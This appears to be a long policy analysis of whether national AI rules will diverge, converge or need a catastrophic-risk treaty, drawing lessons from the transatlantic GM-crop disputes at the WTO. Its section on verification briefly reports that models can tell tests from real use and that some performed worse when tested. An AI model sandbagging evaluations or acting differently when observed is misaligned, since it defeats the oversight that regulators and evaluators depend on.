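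If states do carry out sabotage but keep it small, the result is harder to classify than missile strikes on data centres, which would be conflict by any definition. MIRI describes war games in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both carried on more slowly. Governments already tolerate a great deal of spying and hacking, so this could last for years. It would not be stable divergence, though, because neither side would accept the attacks as legitimate, and each would have a reason to strike harder when its attacks failed.

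To avoid the choice between these outcomes, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each invests in its own AI and protects its infrastructure against attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favour resilience over limits on the pace of AI. But stronger defences would make a project harder to observe and stop, which Hendrycks and Khoja think would invite panic.

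### Whether AI matters more than crops did

Differing rules on genetically modified crops did not lead to conflict, so anyone who expects differing AI rules to do so must assume that AI matters more to governments. This is plausible. Chhangani and Kumar describe an American action plan that treats AI as decisive for economic and military competition, and no government described soybeans that way. They also note that the EU promised to buy $40 billion of American chips as part of a trade agreement, so AI is already part of tariff negotiations.

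But higher stakes increase the damage from a fight as well as the value of winning it. European companies depend on American models and cloud services, and American companies want European customers, so a trade war over AI would hurt both sides far more than one over maize. Similarly, any fear that might drive China to bomb an American data centre would have to outweigh its fear of nuclear retaliation. The view that divergence ends in conflict must therefore assume that governments will come to value winning the dispute more than they fear the damage.

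Conflict also requires the weaker side to keep its rules under pressure. A small country that depends on American trade or protection might quickly change them instead, ending the divergence without escalation.

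## The view that the regimes will grow alike

Differences between AI rules could also fade before governments fight over them. Companies might follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere because one product is cheaper to run than several, and other governments might then copy those rules. Or governments might drop their rules one after another to help their companies keep up with foreign rivals. In either case, developers would face much the same duties everywhere, but those duties would be heavy in the first case and close to nothing in the second.

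### How European rules could spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect, explains it mainly by what companies do. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* quotes her view that "market forces alone are often sufficient" to make an EU standard global. The usual example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Many multinationals found it simpler to apply the GDPR to all their operations. Foreign governments can also write EU-style rules into their own law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) judged both kinds of spread likely for parts of the AI Act, two years before it became law.

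Network Law Review's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* lists Bradford's five conditions. The EU market must be big enough that companies want to be in it. The EU must be able to design and enforce its rules. The rules must be strict enough that a company meeting them will probably satisfy other countries' rules too. Their target must be inelastic, so that strict rules do not drive business elsewhere. The product must be non-divisible, meaning a company cannot cheaply make one version for the EU and another for everyone else.

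Frontier AI meets the condition on market size. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the company might leave the EU if its rules proved too strict, but OpenAI still sells there. Frontier AI also largely meets the condition on inelasticity, which *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes as producers' limited ability to shift their business away from the regulating market. A developer can move its headquarters or data centres but not its European customers, and the AI Act applies to what it sells them.

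The EU's ability to enforce its AI rules is uneven. Its technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time for the rules on high-risk uses. For frontier models, it relies on one body, the European AI Office, which can open investigations, inspect companies and demand information. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the office can also charge companies that keep breaking the rules up to 5% of their average daily turnover.

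The condition on strictness is only partly met. A developer that fully complies with EU rules must still hire outside auditors for Illinois and pass a security assessment before offering an influential service to the Chinese public. EU rules might serve as a base for a worldwide compliance programme, but they cannot replace other jurisdictions' rules.

### Whether one product for the whole world is cheaper

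Non-divisibility, meaning that a developer cannot comply in one market alone, matters most, and whether it holds differs from duty to duty. Training a frontier model is so expensive that no developer will train a second one for Europe. Duties that apply to the model itself, such as documenting its training data or attacking it to find weaknesses, therefore have effects everywhere. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability while testing for the EU, the finding applies to the model that all its customers use.

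Duties on the service are much easier to confine to one market, because a provider of hosted access can adjust its filters and labels by country. It can also file a report in Brussels without publishing it elsewhere, or launch a model in the United States months before Europe. So the Brussels effect could plausibly spread testing without spreading the decisions based on it. A developer that judges a model too risky for Europe could still sell it in countries that allow it.

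Some evidence suggests that companies outside Europe are paying attention to the EU AI Act. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cite the Act in their disclosures are based outside the EU, and more of these are in the United States than in any other country. But an American company that sells in Europe has to deal with the Act anyway. The Brussels effect would show up only if such a company gave its American customers the same protection, and the disclosures do not show whether any do. The article also concedes that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by building Europe-only versions of their products.

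Few governments have copied the Act. The think tank CEPA blames its complexity, its timing and the cost of the checks that high-risk systems must pass before sale. Britain and Japan, by contrast, let companies release a system and monitor it afterwards. CEPA thinks a serious AI accident could still lead governments to look for a ready-made law. Brookings argued, in an article from before the Act passed, that Europe's influence could gradually weaken because it depends on Europe being better at digital regulation than others, and other countries are building that capacity too.

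The two speakers on AI at a George Washington University conference in June 2026 were also sceptical. According to Gundani-Charumbira, the policy researcher Joseph Dunne said that the EU had conceived the AI Act to repeat the Brussels effect but would probably not succeed. The political scientist Andreas Jungherr called the effect "Brussels fan fiction" and thought the GDPR's compliance costs were a warning to other countries.

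### How rivalry could strip the rules away

Regimes could also grow alike by the opposite route, loosening their rules. The fullest account of this route comes from a critic, Abiri (2025), whose *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a belief he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its holders think each extra month of speed in AI does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight would, so a government should win first and regulate later. If every government reasons this way, each removes its safeguards and all end up exposed.

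Abiri finds much of this reasoning in the United States. President Trump rescinded the previous administration's AI order when he took office in 2025. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which did not become law. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that a patchwork of state laws could undermine American leadership. The evidence from China is thinner. Between the draft and final versions of its 2023 rules on generative AI, China dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accurate output. It kept its content controls, algorithm filings and security assessments, and Abiri himself calls the easing narrow.

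He then argues that the bargain rests on three false assumptions. One is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity for AI. Abiri credits cheaper computation, openly published models, researchers who change employers, and Chinese engineers who learned to do more with fewer chips. These figures are old for this field. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind the best American ones. The lead has not grown into years, which supports Abiri in one respect. That would count for less if AI systems came to do most AI research, because a lead of a few months might then widen by itself.

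Another assumption is that rules slow companies down. Abiri replies with cases from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision and cut the time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress set up a new review system in 1992. These cases show that a predictable regulator is better for business than an unpredictable one, but not that a regulated developer can keep pace with an unregulated one. One of Abiri's own examples suggests that rules do slow companies down. The Chinese company Baidu held back its chatbot for roughly six months while officials completed the required assessment, a long delay in a field where, on his account, whole leads disappear within months.

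The last assumption is that getting there first makes a country safer. Abiri tests it over three periods:

- Over the next year or so, the danger is cheap disinformation and hacking. The main defences against fake content are labels that record where it came from, disclosure duties and legal liability, and all of them depend on regulation.
- Over one to three years, models may help more people to make biological weapons. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.
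- Beyond that, a developer might lose control of a very advanced system, and there may be no second attempt.

Some advocates of an AI race argue that democracies must build the most advanced systems first in order to shape them. Abiri objects that models leak and spread, so an authoritarian government need only obtain a copy and modify it.

His case is strongest on accidents and theft, because domestic rules can make a country's own developers more careful. It is weaker on foreign attackers. An American labelling law does not bind a propaganda unit abroad that runs a Chinese open-weight model, so a country with strict rules gets only part of the protection he describes. His argument also implies, though he does not say so, that countries need not converge on weak rules. If deregulation harms the country that does it, a government can keep its rules even when its rivals drop theirs. The race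 to deregulate then continues only as long as governments believe they benefit from it.

### Which way AI rules moved in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first substantive amendment to the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Makers of products that contain high-risk AI, such as medical devices and toys, have until 2 August 2028.

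The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. It promises simpler rules "without reducing the level of protection". Yet the European Commission had presented its proposal as part of a programme to strengthen European competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens, and some of the changes do soften duties. For example, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, but only to take measures that support this.

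The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk uses looks like the race to deregulate, with American pressure as a further push, but it affects only part of the law. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, including those for the models with the greatest systemic risk. The same amendment widened the AI Office's powers and banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, a ban that began to apply on 2 December. So the EU has not retreated on frontier AI. It will be clearer in December 2027 whether it is giving up on regulating high-risk uses, since a second postponement would be hard to blame on late standards.

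American states moved towards Europe's approach over the same period. At the George Washington University conference, Dunne said the laws of California, New York and Illinois were similar to European legislation. Dunne attributed the similarities between American and European policy to a shared concern that AI should be trustworthy, safe and competitive. The resemblance therefore doesn't prove a Brussels effect, since legislators who worry about the same models may well adopt similar rules without copying one another.

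Gundani-Charumbira concludes from the two speakers that American and European policy diverge much less than people usually claim. That is true of their aims and of some instruments, such as risk-management standards, but less true of the duties they place on developers. The speakers also described a split over who may supply the technology. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would sort cloud and AI providers into four levels of "sovereignty", with American companies able to compete only in the lower two. Two governments could therefore agree on how to test a model and still disagree over who may sell it. Over the same months both sides were trying to cut red tape. A companion summary, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulatory Crosswinds* (2026), covers American deregulation alongside German administrative reform.

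### What three decades did to the rules on GM crops

Governments have been approving GM crops since the 1990s. In *Regulatory Differences in the Approval of GMOs*, the economists de Faria and Wieck (2015) measured whether these decisions grew more alike by comparing importing and exporting countries' approvals of GM cotton, maize and soybean events from 2000 to 2013. Their related paper, *Empirical evidence on the trade impact of asynchronous regulatory approval* (2015), covers 40 countries and gives each pair of countries a score for each crop and year.

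*Measuring the Extent of GMO Asynchronous Approval Using Regulatory Dissimilarity Indices* (2014) uses two kinds of index. A dissimilarity index measures how far two countries' lists of approved events differ, whichever country is stricter. A stringency index measures how much stricter one country is than the other. This matters for trade when the importer is stricter, because an exporter can have trouble selling a crop that the buyer has not approved, but not one that only the buyer has approved.

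The gaps in approvals grew for most pairs of countries. They were considerably smaller when de Faria and Wieck counted only events that companies had put on the market and only cases where the importer was stricter. On that measure, the leading traders had brought their approvals into line over time. In a hypothetical case, an exporter approves 10 events at first and 30 later, while its customer approves 5 and then 15. The gap triples from 5 to 15. But if farmers grow only 12 of the 30 events, and the customer has approved 11 of those, only the remaining one can stop a shipment.

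This convergence is limited, and governments only partly caused it. Because of launch stewardship, the events that reached the market were disproportionately those on which approvals already matched. Not every country kept up, and the potential for disrupted trade was highest for Norway, Switzerland, Thailand and Turkey, and lowest for Japan and South Korea. In 2016 Feedstuffs, a farming trade publication, reported an American scientific council's finding that the difference in approval times between exporters and large importers, especially the EU and China, was still growing.

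On 17 June 2026 the EU changed its rules by adopting a law on plants made with newer techniques such as gene editing. Gene editing alters a plant's own DNA at a chosen place without adding genes from unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that plants made with these techniques fell under the strict law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs). The new law divides them into two categories, according to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*. Once officials have verified that a plant's changes could also have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding, the law treats it like a conventional plant. Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a GMO label.

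The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) gives two motives for the law. The EU wanted a more competitive farm sector, which fits the deregulatory route. It also had trouble enforcing the old law. Laboratories cannot always tell an edited gene from a natural mutation, so inspectors could not reliably apply that law to such plants, whatever politicians thought of it.

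The law leaves much of the old regime in place. It does not cover plants with genes from unrelated species, so nearly all the GM crops behind the transatlantic dispute remain under the old rules. Edited plants cannot enter the lighter category if they tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide, the two most common GM traits. Organic farmers may not use any of the new plants, and national governments may ban the cultivation of the more complex ones. The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and the old law governs every edited plant until then. The European Commission must adopt detailed rules before the new law applies.

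The Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* (2026), which favours biotechnology, says the law brings the EU "somewhat closer" to the American system. But the American system may itself be moving away, since the Department of Agriculture is considering whether to scrap the special rules it has applied to biotech plants since the late 1980s. Even European neighbours that reformed at the same time chose different rules. David Zaruk's *European NGT Regulations*, a January 2026 opinion article in Seed World, notes that British rules depend on the finished plant and EU rules on the technique, while the planned Swiss law would put every technique through the same strict procedure.

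The American and European regimes have not grown alike in three decades. European farmers grow one GM crop, a maize, and only in Spain and Portugal, and most of what American farmers plant would still need a full European authorisation. The biggest traders did converge on the list of products they had to agree on to keep trading. European law also changed slowly, with eight years between the court's ruling and the new law and two more before it applies. Developers replace frontier models within months, so if AI rules converged at the same speed, companies would work under different regimes through many generations of models.

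## The view that only catastrophic risk needs a treaty

Writers who expect separate AI rules to last mostly assume that a country with weak rules harms mainly itself. A middle position is that this holds for privacy, bias and copyright but not for the gravest risks. If one country's developers release a model that helps people make a pandemic virus, strict laws in other countries give little protection. On this view, governments should agree on minimum requirements for developers to address such risks, which any country could exceed, and leave everything else to national law. *The Digital Gorilla*, which reserves catastrophic risks for central institutions, comes close to this position.

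### What coordination gains and what it costs

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, list both the gains and the costs of coordination. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report, which makes no policy recommendations. It names four problems that are harder to solve without strong coordination:

- Harm can occur in countries other than the one where a developer built the system.
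- Companies can move to avoid stricter rules.
- Some governments have much less capacity to regulate than others.
- Incompatible national standards can split markets or make safety measures less effective.

Coordination, however, limits sovereignty and leaves countries less room to experiment with regulation. Countries with different values may negotiate for years and reach an agreement that suits none of their economies or legal traditions well. Bengio and colleagues do not settle where the benefits of coordination outweigh these drawbacks.

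Most drawbacks of a treaty grow with the number of subjects it covers, so one answer is to limit it to catastrophic risk. A world treaty on copyright rules for AI would end many useful national experiments to prevent harm that stays mostly within each country. An engineered virus could do enormous harm abroad, so other countries would suffer if any government's experiment failed. Even a narrow treaty can take years to negotiate, though, while the best models improve month by month.

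A shared minimum could also weaken the race to deregulate that Abiri describes, provided governments believed that their rivals were keeping to it.

### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, an August 2023 report by Robert Trager and eleven co-authors, develops one design, called jurisdictional certification. States agree on standards for how a government must oversee AI developers on its territory. An international organisation then checks each government against those standards and certifies the country as a whole, rather than individual companies or models. Surveys of the field, including *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), cite the report.

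Members penalise uncertified countries by restricting trade. Each member bans imports from these countries of any goods made with the help of AI. Members can also refuse to sell these countries specialised chips and other things that AI developers need. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so a member that continued this trade would risk losing its own certificate.

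Trager and his co-authors borrowed from the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which rates countries' controls on money laundering. The task force cannot fine anyone, but banks treat countries on its lists with suspicion, and governments work hard to get off them.

The design lets countries keep different laws as long as their oversight meets the standard. It also gives companies a reason to want their government to join. But the ban on trade with outsiders is itself a market ban over AI rules, and if an excluded country retaliated, the scheme would produce the conflict it was meant to prevent. The scheme is most likely to work when the outsiders are few and economically weak. The import ban would also be hard to apply, since nobody can test a machine part to find out which model helped design it. The scheme would cover only civilian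 AI, not military projects.

### Building the minimum through trade agreements

Countries could instead write common AI rules into free-trade agreements between two or a few partners. Kushe and Mugdha (2025) recommend this in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* because they think a global AI treaty is improbable. They call such agreements "not a substitute for multilateralism" and hope the agreements will lead to a wider framework.

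They want each agreement to define terms such as "high-risk AI system" and to include a schedule for revising the definitions. A standing committee could update the technical annexes and carry out joint audits. Promises to "endeavour" to do something would become binding by set dates. The clause most relevant to catastrophic risk would require each partner to tell the other about safety incidents and system failures that might cross the border.

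Existing agreements are far from this. Only 18 trade agreements deal with AI substantively, and most of their language is aspirational. Kushe and Mugdha also cite a WTO count from October 2025, which found explicit AI provisions in just 2% of regional trade and digital economy agreements. The first agreement with a separate article on AI, between Australia and Singapore in 2020, committed them only to best efforts.

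Many of Kushe and Mugdha's proposals concern data flows, access to computing power and jointly developed models, so their agreements would go well beyond a minimum in some areas. They would also leave gaps where the risk is greatest. Bilateral agreements can help two partners trade under different rules, but a dangerous release could come from any country without such an agreement. The United States and China have no free-trade agreement that they could add a clause to.

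### What governments had agreed by December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, none of the year's international initiatives legally obliged any government to do anything about frontier AI.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, contains the most detailed promises. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The declaration stayed open to others. A copy published a day later by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the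 United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The signers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. This is close to what advocates of a shared minimum want covered. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways to shut them down, even during training. Other promises are weaker. Developers will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signers will obey the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a developer whose government has set none promises very little by this. They recognise the value of sharing information on incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The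 text has no deadlines, penalties or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

At a summit in Barbados two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that governments could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (AFP, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His appeals are not binding. The Security Council can bind every UN member,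 but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, calls for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries and sets no safety duties.

Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea of an AI safety organisation with G7 counterparts in September (Karadeglija 2026, *Minister says he’s working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December he was still saying that governments needed to set one up very quickly (Karadeglija 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The name echoes the Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney once chaired. That board makes recommendations about banks and markets, and its members put them into their own law. If Canada follows the same model, its board would not bind governments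 either, though it might influence them.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from 30 November, lists four "guardrails":

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
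- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact is still only an aim, with no text to sign. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks drag on, Britain could have neither an international agreement nor its own AI law.

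The EU is also trying again for a global pact, through the G7, the G20 and the UN. European officials hope the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will make one easier to reach, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). So far the effort has added no obligations beyond those the AI Act already imposes on companies that sell in Europe. Congress can't make a treaty by itself, since the president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them. It could pass a domestic law like the EU's, which would create part of a shared minimum without a treaty.

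Companies have gone further than their home governments. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 4 December) reported that Google and Nvidia, neither of which had signed in Paris, had joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft in accepting ten principles for responsible development. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted these Dumfries House Principles after a meeting with King Charles III. They are company pledges that governments have no duty to enforce.

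### Whether governments could check compliance

A shared minimum does little good if governments cannot tell whether others keep to it. Bengio and colleagues explain why testing models, the obvious method, has become less reliable. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, and in experiments some have performed worse in tests than elsewhere. Teams that attack a model to find its weaknesses may reach different results depending on their instructions and access. Inspectors could instead count the computation used in training, but this would miss the additional computation that developers now use to improve models' performance when they answer.

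Verification is hard even within one jurisdiction. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups complained that the EU's strictest duties for frontier models depend on what developers declare about themselves.

Supporters can reply that inspectors can check simpler facts, such as whether a developer ran the tests it reported, without fully understanding a model. The open letter asks the EU to build the capacity for such checks. Certification makes the task easier still, because an outsider can see whether a national regulator has the staff and legal powers to do its job.

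These checks would catch a negligent government more easily than a dishonest one, since a secret project does not appear in a regulator's files. They would still address a good part of the problem, because people who worry about accidents and careless releases are mostly worried about negligence.

### An agreement without Washington or Beijing

The most serious objection is the absence of the United States and China. The United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models released in 2024 and China produced 24.2%, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. A minimum standard that binds everyone else would have little effect in the places where a catastrophe is most likely to start.

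American policy is not moving towards a treaty. In September 2026, when Canada and 19 other countries called at the UN for stronger oversight of AI, the United States rejected any push to regulate AI (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). The same month, President Trump brought together AI executives, who signed an agreement mainly about self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

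One reply is that a treaty can start without the largest powers. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on moving living GM organisms across borders, has operated for more than twenty years without the United States. But a non-member's uncontrolled AI would threaten other countries far more than its GM maize does. Members could try to force outsiders to join by restricting trade, as they would under certification. European and Canadian companies would then have to give up the American models and cloud services they depend on, so few governments would carry out the threat.

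American companies have signed where their government has not, which is more promising because companies can apply a promise wherever they operate. But a study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

Others would bring the United States and China in through the G20, where both are members. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the British plan but insists that it needs both countries on board. China has shown some interest. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies made safety pledges coordinated by the country's AI Industry Alliance. China also nominated an expert to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*, while the United States is not on the report's published list of nominating countries. Each government also has reason to fear an accident in the other's laboratories. A narrow deal between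 the two would probably reduce the danger more than a broad declaration by fifty other countries.

### Where the line would fall

Governments would also have to say which risks are catastrophic and which models can cause them. They have no common way to identify those models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions define the models they regulate. Fifteen use a written description or name the kind of content a model produces, while the EU and South Korea also set numerical thresholds, which differ tenfold.

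There is more agreement on the risks themselves. Frontier developers' published safety frameworks mostly cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced hacking, and AI that acts autonomously. Only a minority also cover risks such as discrimination. A treaty could cover the shared dangers and keep the details in an annex that members revise regularly, as Kushe and Mugdha suggest for trade agreements.

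The core of catastrophic risks that a treaty would cover is hard to define. The frameworks set different thresholds for action and seldom put a number on acceptable risk, whereas regulators do so for aviation and nuclear power. Some rules also serve both safety and other aims. The EU makes developers summarise their training data partly for the sake of copyright holders, but the choice of data also affects safety, because researchers have kept models from learning dangerous biology by filtering it. A treaty could avoid some of this difficulty by specifying a result, such as a model that cannot help a novice build a biological weapon, and letting each country decide how to achieve it.

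Hacking is the hardest case for a treaty limited to catastrophic risk. The same skills let an attacker empty one person's bank account or shut down a hospital system, so any threshold for catastrophe will look arbitrary to someone. Governments also want hacking tools for their own intelligence services, so they are unlikely to accept strict limits on those tools or let foreigners inspect them.

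## How governments fought over GM crops

The forecasts of stable divergence and of conflict disagree about how an exporting country responds when another country's rules shut out its product. Two such disputes over GM crops have reached a ruling. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case against the EU at the WTO in 2003. Twenty years later, the United States brought one against Mexico under the USMCA, their trade agreement with Canada. The complaining governments won both cases, but neither ruling led to sanctions.

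### The complaint against the EU

The United States and Canada opened the case on 13 May 2003, and Argentina followed a day later. The three governments objected to the EU's halt in approvals, to delays in handling particular products, and to bans that several member countries kept on crops the EU had already approved. The United States also told the panel that Europe's example had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GM crops. The Cato Institute had raised the same worry about precedent.

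The EU first argued that it had no moratorium. No law or published decision had announced one, and the EU said each application was still pending for its own reasons, such as a request for more data.

The complaint relied mainly on the SPS Agreement, the WTO's agreement on food, animal and plant safety. Under this agreement each government chooses how much risk to accept, and it may be stricter than international standards. In return it takes on several duties:

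- It needs sufficient scientific evidence for a restriction and must base the restriction on a risk assessment.
- If the evidence is too thin for an assessment, it may act provisionally while it looks for more.
- It must complete its approval procedures without "undue delay".

A government may refuse even a small risk, but it has to show that the risk exists. This rule works well for contaminated meat but less well for GM crops, because many Europeans objected to them for reasons that risk assessments don't measure, such as distrust of the seed companies or of the officials who vouched for the crops.

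A WTO panel is supposed to report in about six months. The panel on GM crops took three years, from August 2003 to September 2006, because the parties jointly asked for more time and the panel decided to consult scientists. By then the EU had been approving GM crops again for two years. The delay probably helped prevent escalation, because WTO members may not lawfully retaliate before they win a case, and the complaining countries had less to object to by the time the panel reported.

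### What the panel decided and what it left alone

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which handled the American side of the case, reports in its chronology, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, that the panel found a general moratorium in practice, though not in law, between June 1999 and August 2003. The moratorium broke the SPS Agreement because it caused undue delay. The panel also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products the complainants listed.

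The panel rejected the other SPS claims against the moratorium, including the claim that the EU had acted without a risk assessment. According to a legal summary from InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental treaties, the moratorium was not a safety measure because it did not set a level of protection. The EU had decided to delay its decisions, so it could comply by making them.

The panel ruled against the national bans because none of them rested on a proper risk assessment. The EU had defended them as provisional precautions, but that exception applies only when there is too little evidence to assess the risk. The EU's own regulators had already assessed these crops and found them safe enough to sell.

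The ruling did not settle whether GM food is safe. Third World Network, which campaigns against GM crops, pointed this out in its *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* as soon as the interim findings leaked. The panel also did not decide whether GM products are "like" their conventional counterparts. A finding that they are would have limited how differently a government could treat them. The panel did not question the EU's right to require approval before sale, either. American officials could fairly say that they had won, but they gained very little on these questions of principle.

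The panel also avoided the largest legal question. The EU argued that the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a serious danger before the science is certain, had become a general rule of international law. In its report, WTO's *European Communities* (2006), the panel noted that lawyers still disagreed about this and took no position, because it could decide the case without one.

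The EU also pointed to the Cartagena Protocol on GM organisms, which takes a precautionary approach. The panel held that it did not have to interpret WTO law in light of a treaty that did not bind every WTO member, and the United States had never joined the protocol. Some lawyers have criticised that reasoning, and later panels need not follow it. But if they do, countries that signed an AI safety treaty and then barred imports from non-members, as under the certification scheme proposed by Trager and his co-authors, could not count on the treaty as a defence.

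### The American sanctions that never came

WTO members adopted the report in November 2006, and the EU received twelve months to comply, later extended to 11 January 2008. The next few weeks looked like the start of a trade war:

- On 17 January the United States asked the WTO for permission to suspend trade concessions, which in practice usually means higher tariffs.
- On 6 February the EU objected.
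- On 7 February France announced that it would extend a ban on the only GM crop then grown commercially in the EU.
- On 8 February the WTO sent the American request to arbitration, which would have fixed the permitted amount of retaliation.
- On 15 February the United States and the EU together asked the arbitrator to stop work, and three days later the arbitrator did.

The two sides had planned the pause. They had announced an agreement on procedure on 14 January, before the American request. WTO rules give a winning government only a short time after the deadline to ask for retaliation on favourable terms, so the United States filed its request to preserve that right. Under the agreement, it could restart the arbitration only after another panel had examined whether the EU had complied. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology*, a briefing for the US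 Congress, the administration said it would hold off seeking such a ruling while it tried to normalise trade. The United States has never sought one, and USTR's chronology still lists the case as "pending".

France extended its ban on growing GM maize on the eve of the meeting about sanctions, and the United States still agreed to pause the sanctions process eight days later. According to the WTO summary of that month's meeting, the US delegation called the French move disappointing and complained that more than 40 applications were waiting, one of them for over ten years. The EU answered that it had approved 17 products since the panel began and that dialogue was the better way to handle such a sensitive subject.

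Approvals continued, and the EU's count rose to 21 by July 2009 and to 34 by December 2010, according to the WTO's *EC — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2010). That is about four products a year before February 2008 and about six a year afterwards. The ruling and the suspended threat may have sped up approvals, but so may the growing number of applications, and approvals had resumed before the panel ruled. Meanwhile, BIO (2009), the American biotechnology industry's lobby, counted 70 products awaiting approval in July 2009, up from 40 a year earlier, and said that the European system "continues to be broken".

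### How Canada and Argentina settled

Canada and Argentina kept extending the EU's deadline by a few weeks or months at a time while officials talked, and never asked for permission to retaliate. Canada specifically wanted to sell GM canola, a type of oilseed rape, which the EU had kept out since the mid-1990s. By March 2009 the EU had granted the last approvals Canada's growers were waiting for, according to the Manitoba Co-operator's *End of EU dispute seen as gain for Canada’s canola*. Canada dropped its case four months later.

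In return, the EU promised little more than twice-yearly meetings between officials from the two sides to discuss access for biotech products. According to the European Commission's *Commission Press Release (IP/09/1142), 15 July 2009* (2009), the EU was not expected to change its rules on GM products, as no one had challenged the rules themselves at the WTO. Argentina signed a similar settlement in Buenos Aires on 18 March 2010. According to *EU and Argentina Settle WTO Case on GMOs* (2010) from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotech crops, the twice-yearly talks were to cover the progress of applications in both directions and any measures by EU member countries that affected trade.

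Neither settlement included compensation or a timetable for future approvals. Canada was satisfied because it had sought particular approvals and received them. The United States grows a wider range of GM crops and submits new ones to regulators every year, so no fixed list of approvals could resolve its complaint.

### Eighteen years of status reports

The EU still reports on the American case to the WTO's dispute settlement meetings every month, and by July 2026 it had filed 210 addenda to its original status report. In a typical one, the European Union's *European Communities* (2024), the EU says in a single sentence that it has settled with Argentina and Canada and remains ready to talk to the United States.

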